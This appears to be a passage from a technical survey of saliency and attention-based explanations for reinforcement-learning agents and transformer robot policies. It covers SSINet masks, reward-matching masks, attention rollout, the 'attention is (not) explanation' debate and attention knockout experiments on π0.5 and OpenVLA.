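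The more serious problem is that retraining produces a different agent. In Itaya and colleagues' tests, only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen in Seaquest. Its maps highlight the oxygen gauge, so anyone who used them to explain the original A3C agent would credit it with a skill it lacked. Shi and colleagues' objection therefore holds for an agent already in use, but it matters little to a team that is still choosing a design, provided the team deploys the agent it has examined.

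Researchers can also use attention to compare training methods. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) does this for transformer-based agents in simulated driving. Over 31 scenarios, the agents' attention to other road users rose with the risk of collision, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. Agents whose reward included a penalty for near-collisions also paid more attention to other road users when there was no danger. In 16 of the 26 scenarios that qualified for this comparison, they paid on average 151% more than agents with a minimal reward. The difference suggests that the penalty taught the agents to keep watching traffic. Confirming this would require hiding the other vehicles and checking whether the driving of agents trained with the penalty suffers more.

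## Masks trained to explain a finished agent

Shi and colleagues avoid retraining the agent by training a second network, the self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet), to produce explanation masks for it. They call these attention masks, although SSINet doesn't compute them with an attention mechanism.

### How SSINet learns to draw a mask

The agent consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a grid of features, and a small two-layer network that turns the features into an action. SSINet borrows the feature extractor as its encoder and adds a decoder, which enlarges the grid step by step to the size of the image. Together they form a U-Net, a design from image segmentation (the task of outlining objects). Training proceeds as follows:

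1. Train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, then freeze all its weights.
2. Let it act, and record 50,000 images s together with its output π(s) for each.
3. Have the decoder produce a mask m for a recorded image, with one value between 0 and 1 per pixel.
4. Multiply the image by the mask and run the frozen agent on the result.
5. Adjust the decoder, and nothing else, to reduce the loss:

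$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m_i\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises any change in the agent's output, which is a set of action probabilities in a game and a speed and steering angle in driving. The second adds up the mask values and multiplies the sum by α, which penalises every visible pixel. Without it, a mask full of ones would minimise the loss without explaining anything. The agent's own outputs serve as the targets, so training needs no labelled images.

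Reusing the encoder speeds up training, and Shi and colleagues argue that it also reduces overfitting and keeps the mask compatible with the agent. But it makes the method a little less general. In their experiments, the feature extractor had the same architecture as the segmentation encoder, so the decoder fit. An agent with a very different design would need a matching decoder or a separately trained encoder.

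The mask also has only one value per position, applied to every channel of the input. For an Atari agent, the channels are the four stacked frames, so the mask cannot show which frame mattered.

### A perturbation that looks like attention

Unlike Itaya and colleagues' built-in masks, SSINet's masks play no part in the agent's decisions. They estimate how much of a frame could be darkened before the agent acted differently. A blur map measures something similar by testing one fixed spot at a time, while SSINet uses gradients through the frozen agent to search for a good combination of pixels.

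Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced this kind of search for classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes a class score collapse, while their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. SSINet's objective is similar to the preservation game, but it is trained to keep the whole output unchanged.

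Fong and Vedaldi ran a new 300-step search for every image. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) instead trained a network to produce the mask in one pass, which let it process over a hundred images per second. Like SSINet's, their network was a U-Net with a frozen encoder. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) also trains a small explanation network for a finished model. SSINet's main novelty is therefore its application to agents.

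Training SSINet involves going through its 50,000 pairs 30 times, which makes 1.5 million masked images. The same number of forward passes would produce blur maps for about 5,800 frames, at 257 passes per map, and training also requires backward passes. Once trained, SSINet produces each new mask in a single pass.

### What the mask values mean

For the three-patch agent, with one mask value each for the ball, the paddle and the score display, the loss is

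$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(4\min(0.8\,m_b,\, 0.5) + 0.6\,m_p - 2.6\big)^2 + \alpha\,(m_b + m_p + m_s)$$

The display's mask value appears only in the penalty, so its best value is 0. The ball can dim from 0.8 to 0.5 without affecting the output, so its mask value falls to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Dimming the paddle at all changes the output, and the mask value that best balances this change against the penalty is 1 − α/0.36, or 0 once α reaches 0.36.

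At α = 0.06 the best mask is (0.625, 0.83, 0). It gives the paddle a higher value than the ball, although the ball contributes 2.0 of the output of 2.6. The mask shows how much each patch can dim before the loss in accuracy outweighs the benefit of dimming it, which is a poor guide to how much the patch contributes.

Shi and colleagues concede that reading importance from the mask values is "not strictly verifiable". They propose training several masks with increasing α and seeing which regions remain. For the three-patch agent, the best mask at α = 0.4 is (0.625, 0, 0), which correctly keeps only the ball, the more important patch. In Duckietown, nearby lane lines stayed in the mask at higher α than distant ones, as did the inner sides of the lines compared with the outer sides.

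The ranking can still be wrong, because the penalty applies to each pixel the mask keeps. Suppose the ball covers ten pixels that each add 0.2 to the output, while the paddle is a single pixel that adds 0.6. At α = 0.4, the best mask hides the whole ball and keeps the paddle, even though the ball contributes 2.0 in total. Raising α therefore ranks objects by their effect per pixel, which puts large objects at a disadvantage.

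*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes α by fixing the area of the mask and finding the best mask for each of several areas. This makes masks easier to compare, but large objects still take up more of the allowed area.

### Agents that see only the masked pixels

To compare SSINet with other methods, Shi and colleagues trained new agents that could see only the pixels selected by each method's maps. These are the average returns over five training runs:

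| Game | SSINet | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet's masks clearly preserved more of what an agent needs to play, partly because SSINet trains its masks to work as cut-outs and the other two methods do not. The comparison omits results for new agents trained on full frames, as well as how much of the screen each method left visible.

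A further problem with letting new agents learn from masked images is that the mask itself can convey the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train the mask network together with a network that predicts from the masked image. One such method classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single visible pixel. A single pixel contains very little information about a digit, so the mask network must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

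SSINet cannot develop such a code together with its own agent, because the agent is frozen and cannot learn to read it. But the new agents in the table can learn, and Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining tests like these can pick up whatever the masks encode. In Seaquest, for example, a mask could show the surface of the water when oxygen is low and the enemies when it isn't. A new agent could then play well without seeing the oxygen gauge, and the test would not reveal that the mask had left it out.

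Jethani and colleagues address this by training the evaluating network on randomly masked images, so that the mask's shape carries no information during training. Shi and colleagues did not include such a control in their tests. Nothing suggests that SSINet's masks contain an elaborate code, but the results in the table can't rule out a simple one.

### Measuring overlap with the lane lines

In Duckietown, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the "true" features. They then scored each mask by its feature overlapping rate (FOR), which is the share of the true features that it keeps, and its background elimination rate (BER), the share of the background that it hides:

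$$\text{FOR} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{BER} = \frac{|B| - |B \cap E|}{|B|}$$

E is the area the mask keeps, T is the true features, and B is everything else. A Duckietown image has 19,200 pixels. If the lines cover 1,000 of them and the mask keeps 900 line pixels and 1,820 background pixels, both rates are 0.9.

The researchers trained masks with different values of α for the same agent and let it drive on the masked images. The table gives R², the share of the variation in average return that each measure accounts for:

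| Measure | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOR | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.271 |
| BER | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| FOR × BER | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.504 |
| F1 score | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.148 | 0.161 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent drives well only if it notices the lines and ignores the background. But the F1 score, another standard measure of overlap, barely predicts return. It penalizes background pixels much more heavily when the lines are thin (the mask in the example would score only 0.48). So how strongly overlap predicts return depends a good deal on how one combines the two kinds of error.

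The results support the idea that the agent needs the lines, since it drives worse when the mask hides them. However, FOR and BER measure the plausibility of explanations, because the researchers decided which features count as "true".

Shi and colleagues also use the two rates to explain why agents trained with the PPO algorithm drove better than those trained with SAC or TD3. The masks for all three kept most of the lines, but those for SAC and TD3 also kept a lot of background. They compare five network architectures in a similar way, but the interpretation there is less certain. SSINet shares its encoder with the agent, so changing the architecture also changes the explainer. If a mask keeps a lot of background, the agent could be looking at the background, or the new explainer could be worse at hiding it.

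### Attention shift, or a lost explainer?

The Duckietown agent learned to drive on a simple map and often failed on harder ones. In one failure, it had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, which it had never encountered in training. The mask gradually moved from the white edge line to the grass and water, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to this change, which they call attention shift.

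They may be right, but SSINet had not been trained on such a corner either. Its decoder learned from images that the agent collected on the training map, so the wandering mask could be a failure of the explainer.

Another of their results supports this concern. They compared the agent's average return on full and masked images across ten maps, and it did better with masked images on nine. The exception was the S-turn map with city scenery, one of the two maps on which they describe attention shift. The mask was probably hiding something useful there. A more direct test would be to paint over the lake and check whether the car then made the turn without the mask.

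The higher returns on the other nine maps raise a different difficulty. SSINet's loss trains the masks to preserve the agent's behaviour, and an agent that behaved exactly as before would get the same return. Shi and colleagues take the higher returns as a sign that the masks filter out irrelevant information. But if removing the background improves the driving, the background must have been affecting the agent, even though it was irrelevant to the task. A faithful explanation of the original agent should therefore show it. The masks leave it out, so they seem to describe a slightly better driver than the original agent.

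The sparsity penalty makes this kind of omission likely. In the three-patch agent at α = 0.4, the masked output is 2.0 instead of 2.6, because including the paddle would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

### Black objects, odd textures and spare evidence

Black pixels are a problem for these masks, as they are for gradient times input. A black pixel's mask value has no effect on the agent's output, so the penalty pushes that value to 0 however much the agent relies on the pixel. Hiding the surroundings also turns them black, so a black object disappears into them. This happened in the game Tennis, where an important feature is black. Shi and colleagues solved this by adding a small value to every pixel, but the agent then gets slightly brighter images than it trained on.

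A more general solution fills the hidden parts with a chosen reference image instead of always using black, much as blur maps blend in a blurred copy. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, compared four references for masks that explain an agent playing Super Mario Bros. They first added pixels back in order of importance and measured the average probability of the agent's chosen action, where higher is better. The game's background colour gave 67.5%, blur 56.9%, the average colour 54.5% and black 51.7%. They then removed the most important pixels first, where a lower probability is better. Black did best at 16.8%, compared with 20.4% for the background colour. They chose the background colour as the best balance.

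Optimised masks can also produce the right output by adding artificial patterns to the image. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks was supposed to delete a pole but instead added sharp patterns to the sky. They countered this by randomly shifting the mask by a few pixels, penalising rough masks and enlarging the mask from a low resolution. Covert and colleagues consider these steps key to the method's convincing pictures. Dabkowski and Gal also penalise roughness, and they fill the hidden parts with either a blurred copy of the image or a noisy colour, chosen at random, so that the mask network can't rely on any one filling.

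SSINet's loss contains none of these safeguards. They may be less necessary here, since Dabkowski and Gal observe that it is harder for a network trained on many images to produce such patterns than for a search on a single image. A simple check would be to shift or smooth SSINet's masks slightly and see whether the agent still acts the same way.

The preservation game can also leave out evidence that the agent uses. If either of two interchangeable pellets is enough to attract the agent, the mask may show only one because that uses fewer pixels. Dabkowski and Gal add a term that penalises the mask if the classifier can still recognise the object in the hidden part of the image. For agents, Zuo and colleagues similarly require that the hidden part leave the agent undecided between actions, which would force both pellets into the mask. They also produce a separate mask for every action and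 train the mask for the chosen action to favour that action over the others. They compared their method with five others, but not with SSINet.

Shi and colleagues' main argument for SSINet is that it avoids the drawbacks of attention, but they did not compare it with any agent that has built-in attention, so its advantage over attention is so far one of convenience. Such an agent has both a policy network and attention weights, so one could freeze it, train SSINet on it and see where the masks and the weights differ. Hiding those regions would then show which map was closer to what the agent used.

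### Masks for whole episodes

In 2021, Shi and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions with the temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) model. It builds on Granger causality, the idea from economics that a cause helps to predict its later effects. In TSCI, part of the input is causal if the agent chooses actions closer to the optimal action a\* with it than without it.

Nobody knows the optimal action, so they replace the definition with an upper bound. If a is the agent's action on the full image, ã its action on the masked image and D a distance between actions, the triangle inequality gives

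$$D(a^*, \tilde a) - D(a^*, a) \le D(\tilde a, a)$$

The right-hand side does not contain a\*, so they minimise that. Adding it up over an episode, with s̃ for the masked image, gives the objective, which apart from a constant is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Big[ D\big(\pi(\tilde s_t), \pi(s_t)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert V(\tilde s_t) - V(s_t)\rVert_2 \Big] + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert m_t \rVert_1$$

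This objective is close to SSINet's loss, but adds a discounted sum over time and an optional term that also keeps the value estimate V the same. It retains little of the causal definition. Suppose the optimal steering angle is 0.20 and the agent chooses 0.15. A mask that leads it to choose 0.18 improves the action, but the objective penalises this as much as a change to 0.12.

The training images come from episodes that the agent played without a mask, so a mask at one step does not affect which images come next. For an agent without memory, the sum of losses over time is therefore just a weighted average of single-step losses. The sum matters more for agents with memory, because a masked frame can affect their later actions.

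Unlike SSINet, TSCI shows which of the four stacked frames matter. In Enduro, its masks highlighted cars mainly in the last two frames. Shi and colleagues tested this by hiding part of the content of various frames from the agent. Hiding part of the latest frame lowered the return more than hiding part of any one of the first three, which made little difference. When they hid part of the last three frames or all four, the agent's performance nearly collapsed. This check is useful because it compares the masks with the behaviour of the unmodified agent.

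New agents that saw only the pixels TSCI selected scored 2,903 in Enduro and 2,517 in Seaquest, compared with 2,369 and 2,085 for the perturbation method SARFA. TSCI's results are 5% and 7% higher than SSINet's, but the 2021 paper did not run the two methods side by side.

It did compare three training objectives on the same mask network, and TSCI's objective matched the agent's long-term behaviour most closely. One of the measures was TSCI's own objective without discounting, which favours TSCI. With all three objectives, the masked agent's average return was at least as high as the original's, which raises the same puzzle as SSINet's better driver.

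### Matching rewards instead of actions

Yang and colleagues object to the common assumption behind SSINet and TSCI, which is that a good mask should reproduce the agent's actions. A car that steers left by 0.12 avoids an oncoming vehicle just as well as one that steers by 0.15. A mask that has to reproduce the exact angle may highlight things that matter only for the last few hundredths. They therefore require the masked agent to earn the same reward:

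$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[-D\big(R(s, \pi(s)),\; R(s, \pi(m \odot s))\big)\Big] - \alpha\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here D measures the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the three-patch agent moves right whenever its output is at least 1, and every move to the right earns the same reward. The best mask is then about (0.31, 0, 0) for any small α. It dims the ball to 0.25, just enough for an output of 1, and hides the paddle.

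The game or simulator that produces the reward provides no gradients, so the decoder cannot learn from J the way SSINet does. In their RL-in-RL method, Yang and colleagues instead treat the mask network as a reinforcement learning agent that earns a higher reward the more closely the two original rewards agree. Each episode lasts one step because the two versions of the agent would no longer see the same image after taking different actions. A longer version applies the mask for one step, lets the original agent continue, and compares the rewards over several steps.

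In the test with new agents, the masks performed about as well as SSINet's, with returns of 2,802 in Enduro, 2,561 in Seaquest and 738 in Space Invaders. (The scores for blur and gradient maps are the same in all three papers, so the later papers probably reused them. Small differences between the three mask methods therefore mean little.)

The two kinds of mask differed more in Duckietown. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line, while reward matching highlighted mainly the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the road and let the original agent drive. Its return hardly changed without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and dropped sharply without the right one. This is good evidence that the reward-based mask highlighted what the agent needs to drive well.

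Yang and colleagues go further and call the attention to the yellow line redundant, even "fake". They trained another agent on roads without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line when used to explain that agent. They consider it obvious that the line doesn't affect this agent's decisions, but a network can respond to things it never saw in training, and a yellow line looks a lot like a white one. Comparing the agent's steering with and without the line would have shown whether the line affects it.

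Another of their experiments suggests that the line does influence steering, at least for the original agent. The agent's actions on masked images matched its actions on full images less closely when they removed the yellow line, and more closely when they added two more. The line apparently helps the agent reproduce its exact steering, even though the agent could earn the same reward without it. If so, action matching correctly identified what affects the agent's behaviour, while reward matching identified what affects the outcome. Beechey and colleagues draw the same distinction for Shapley values. Yang and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that action-based masks help people predict what the agent will do, and they hope the two approaches can complement each other.

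Reward matching also has a weakness in games where rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps bring a nonzero reward. On most other steps, the masked and unmasked agents both get zero whatever the mask shows, so the one-step objective doesn't train the mask to keep anything. The method still produced sensible-looking masks for Pong, presumably because the decoder generalised from the few steps with a reward. Comparing rewards over more steps should help, but Yang and colleagues show its effect only in Duckietown, where looking ten steps ahead made the masks highlight the same lines further down the road.

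## Reading attention in transformers, and whether the weights explain the output

Shi and colleagues' objection about finished agents hardly applies to robot policies such as π0.5 and Evo-1, because these are transformers and a researcher can record their attention weights while the robot works. The researcher still has to turn the weights into a map, though, and a large weight does not always mean a large influence on the output.

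### From many matrices to one map

A common vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and adds a summary token, which collects information from the patches and which the model uses to produce its output. Each head computes a 197-by-197 matrix, in which row *i* contains the weights that position *i* gives to every position. The model computes 144 of these matrices for a single image.

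The simplest map, raw attention, is usually the summary token's row of attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads. For a robot policy, the map uses the movement tokens' rows instead. But by the last layer, each position also holds content from other patches, which earlier layers have mixed in.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces this mixing back to the patches by multiplying the matrices of all *L* layers:

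$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

Here Ā is the average over a layer's heads. The identity matrix *I* represents the residual connection, which adds a position's old content to the attention output.

Suppose that in the first layer, the paddle's position gives a weight of 0.6 to the ball and 0.4 to itself. In the second layer, the movement token gives all its weight to the paddle's position. Raw attention from the second layer would assign all the credit to the paddle. Rollout averages the old content of the paddle's position equally with the new mixture, so after the first layer that position is 0.3 ball and 0.7 paddle. The ball therefore gets 30% of the credit that goes to the image.

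Rollout corrects only roughly for mixing between positions. It assumes that every residual connection carries exactly half the content, and it skips the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, add that averaging the heads can blur important patterns, and that the map contains no information from the output layer, so it is the same whichever class is being explained.

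### When the largest weight adds nothing

Both raw attention and rollout leave out the values, which the weights multiply. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 3, the output is 0.515.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
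| Second | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.090 | 3 | 0.270 | 0.27 |

The first token has two thirds of the weight and adds nothing to the sum, while the third has the smallest weight and adds the most. Yet the first token is not irrelevant. If we delete it, softmax divides its weight between the other two, which now get 0.731 and 0.269, and the output triples. The token's whole influence consists of taking weight away from the others. (Setting its value to zero would change nothing, since the value is zero already, so the answer depends on what "removing" a token means.)

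One correction multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this among several attempts to fix the problems of raw weights. The correction gives the right contributions here, but a length is never negative, so values of −3 and 3 would get the same score.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. For a weighted sum, this derivative is the value itself, so the scores are again 0, 0.245 and 0.270, but a negative value would now get a negative score. In a deep network, the derivative also reflects how later layers use the result. The map therefore depends on which output is chosen, unlike a rollout map.

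Even so, gradient weighting gives the first token a zero. It treats each weight as if it could change alone, although softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to the scores *before* softmax includes this competition. With *w* for a weight, *v* for a value and *o* for the output, the result is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = w_i\,(v_i - o)$$

which gives −0.342, 0.119 and 0.224. The first token now has the largest score in size and the correct sign.

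Relevance propagation passes shares of the output backwards through the network, as it does in convolutional networks. Attention makes this harder because it multiplies a weight by a value, both of which depend on the input, and a rule has to divide the credit between them. AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for these products, for softmax and for the normalisation steps, and keeps the total relevance the same in every layer. Unlike rollout, relevance propagation also covers the feed-forward blocks, but it takes more computation. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds per image for rollout, 0.043 for a gradient-weighted version of rollout and 0.09 for AttnLRP.

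### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the output. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In their main model, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one state per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these states.

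The average rank correlation between the attention weights and gradient scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The weights agreed about as poorly with scores from deleting one word at a time. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of this rise occurred because Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed the gradients, so in the simple encoder each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But the agreement with word deletion, which does not hold attention fixed, also rose, by about 0.375 on average.

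To test whether changing the weights changes the output, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often found that the output barely moved. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" produced the same prediction. There were exceptions. In medical notes on patients with diabetes, for example, a few words decide the answer, and moving the weights away from those words did change the output.

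Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network makes attention weights a poor explanation of the output. The network's state for "was" can contain information about any other word in the review, so a weight on that state is not a weight on the word "was". I think this is the most important point in the dispute, because it applies to any network that mixes its inputs before weighting them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights. The attention component was trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing its weights by hand, separately for each text, creates a combination that training might never produce. They also argue that finding a second set of weights that gives the same output does not make the first set a false explanation. Many sets will give the same output when the answer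 is yes or no and the average film review has 179 words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversaries, models that learn to copy the original's predictions while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. This is a fairer test, and the adversaries still succeeded on film reviews. One scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, where the maximum is about 0.69. Jain and Wallace's claim that very different weights can support the same predictions therefore holds on this dataset, although Wiegreffe and Pinter show that adjusting weights text by text exaggerates how easy it is to find such weights.

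Their reply rests more on another experiment. They gave each model's attention weights to a simple network that looks at words one at a time, and measured how well it could classify texts with them:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
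| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped another network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. This shows that they pick out words that are informative for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words in the way the weights suggest. The adversary computes its answers with its own unusual weights, even though those weights are poor guides for the other network, probably because the recurrent network has moved the useful information to other positions.

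Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. On two sets of news articles, using equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They accept attention as a plausible explanation but advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful one, which puts them closer to Jain and Wallace than the two papers' titles suggest.

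*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Others doubt that the dispute is worth having, and *Order in the Court* cites the question of why anyone needs attention to be faithful when saliency methods already exist. Speed is one answer, and attention also shows which position reads from which, which a saliency map of the input cannot. (Despite its title, Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did not test attention weights. Their "attention" means maps from methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, applied to a convolutional classifier.)

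### Does the sign match the effect?

Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them cannot distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the feature x\* with the largest score *w* in absolute terms, removes it and records the change in the network's confidence in its original answer:

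$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*), \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$$

A positive score should mean that removing the feature lowers the model's confidence. In the three-token example, raw attention picks the first token, but removing it raises the output by 1.02, which violates this condition. Gradient-weighted attention picks the third token and meets the condition, because removing that token lowers the output by 0.25.

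Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, including questions about photographs, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. These are the shares of violations on three of the datasets:

| Score | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
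| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that raw attention fails because it has no sign, but the third row suggests that this is only part of the reason. Absolute gradients add no sign either, yet they cut the violations for photographs from 40% to 25%. They can only do this by picking better features, so raw attention must also put its largest weight on the wrong region fairly often.

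A raw attention map shows where a network gathers information, not whether that information counts for or against the answer. The map is still useful, but most people look at a bright patch and assume that it supports the decision.

Violations can go undetected in other tests of faithfulness. On two of the models that answer questions about photographs, raw attention had about 40% violations but matched or beat gradient-weighted attention on some standard erasure measures. Those measures remove many features at a time, so one wrong sign among the top-ranked features has little effect on the score. Gradient weighting only partly solves the problem. Its violation rate was 14 percentage points higher on transformers than on the simpler models, and adding layers made almost every method worse.

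### What carries over from words to patches

The mixing argument applies more strongly to vision transformers than to the text models, because every layer mixes the patches again. Rollout is meant to correct for this, but neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested it.

Vision models probably have this redundancy too. Two neighbouring image patches of the same table hold nearly the same content, so a network could shift attention weight from one to the other and produce the same output. This matters less to a viewer than it does in text, where moving the weight from "waste" to "was" completely changes the explanation.

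Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument about flexible weights is somewhat weaker for robots. Many weightings can produce the same yes-or-no answer, but far fewer should reproduce all 50 future actions that Evo-1 outputs at a time. The text experiments provide slight evidence for this, since shuffling the weights changed the answers more in the most open-ended question-answering task.

The test with equal weights would also need a different interpretation for transformers. In the text models, the recurrent network has already processed the whole input before the attention layer runs, so the layer can be dispensable. A transformer uses attention to move information between tokens, so a policy without it would have no access to the camera image. The exact weights could still matter little, and running the policy with equal weights would be an easy way to find out.

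### Bright patches on empty background

Attention maps from vision transformers often show bright spots on blank wall or sky. Even Agrawal and colleagues' gradient-weighted maps for Evo-1 highlight corners of the camera image that are irrelevant to the robot's task. They attribute this to a behaviour that Darcet and colleagues described in 2024. A transformer has to store information about the whole image in some token. A patch of blank wall looks much like its neighbours, so the network can overwrite its token with image-wide information and lose almost nothing. Later layers then read that token, so it gets a large attention weight.

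If this is what happens, the map correctly shows which token the network reads, but a person who sees a piece of wall there will draw the wrong conclusion, because the weight reflects information stored in the token and not the pixels underneath.

Agrawal and colleagues find some support for this explanation in the timing. In a task where the robot puts a bowl on a plate, the corner is nearly dark at first and brightens as the gripper gets close to the objects. In a simple scene with one puck and one hole, the corner never brightens, which they suggest is because there is little to store. However, their maps of another simple scene, in which the robot closes a tap, do highlight corners. They say they have not tested this directly. Stopping other tokens from reading the slot would be a better test than hiding the corner's content, which would leave the slot available for storage.

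Darcet and colleagues address this by adding several register tokens, extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch. The network can store image-wide information in them instead, and the bright spots largely disappear from its attention maps. The network has to be trained with the registers, so Shi and colleagues' objection about retraining applies to a finished policy that lacks them.

Ayyar and colleagues clean up the maps of finished models with a statistical filter. They run rollout separately for each head *h*, so that one informative head does not vanish in an average. Then they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that head's values, and keep a value *a* only if

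$$a \ge \mu_h + K\sigma_h$$

Values that pass the filter become 1 and the rest become 0. The final map adds up the heads, each multiplied by the largest value it had before filtering. A second version multiplies the attention by its gradients first, which makes the map specific to one class.

They tested this on photographs of Mexican buildings by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring the area under the classifier's confidence curve, where lower is better. Plain rollout scored 0.345. Adding the filter lowered this to 0.323, adding gradient weighting instead lowered it to 0.296, and adding both lowered it to 0.282. Gradient weighting helped more than the filter. On photographs with several objects, the four methods scored almost the same, between 0.321 and 0.324.

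The filter removes faint, scattered noise better than it removes storage patches. If a head's values average 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.01, then K = 1 removes everything below 0.015. This includes noise around 0.01, but a background patch with a value of 0.1 remains. Ayyar and colleagues assume that rare, strong values mark important regions, but storage patches also have rare, strong values.

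### Attention maps beside knockout tests

Cutting an attention connection directly tests whether a policy needs what it attends to. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026; not the SSINet group) did this for two robot policies and compared the results with the policies' attention maps. They used LIBERO, which has four suites of simulated tasks. LIBERO-10 has long tasks with several steps, and the other three focus on goals, spatial relations and objects.

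The maps show the average attention from the movement tokens to the image patches during LIBERO-10 runs, and were compared with outlines of the robot and the relevant objects. About 63% of π0.5's image attention and 59% of OpenVLA's fell inside the outlines. The patch with the most attention was inside them 63% of the time for π0.5 and 96% of the time for OpenVLA. In two-step tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, the attention moved from one object to the next.

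These figures are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the outlines cover, since a random map would score that share. A second test compared the brightest tenth of the patches with the outlines, using the same overlap measure as Network Dissection (shared area divided by combined area). The overlap was 0.22 for π0.5 and 0.20 for OpenVLA. These low scores may not mean the maps are poor, because if the outlines covered 40% of the image, even a perfect map could reach no more than 0.25.

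For the knockouts, the researchers changed the attention scores just before softmax so that chosen weights became zero and the others grew to fill the gap, as in the three-token example. They blocked the movement tokens from reading either the image or the text, in every layer, and ran 200 episodes per suite. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Model | Blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
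|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

While generating movements, π0.5 depends almost entirely on direct access to the image, whereas OpenVLA depends even more on the text than on the image. The attention maps can't show this because their scores describe only how attention is distributed *within* the image, not how much the image counts compared with the text. OpenVLA's brightest patch falls on the robot or an object far more reliably than π0.5's, even though OpenVLA can sometimes generate movements without direct access to the image.

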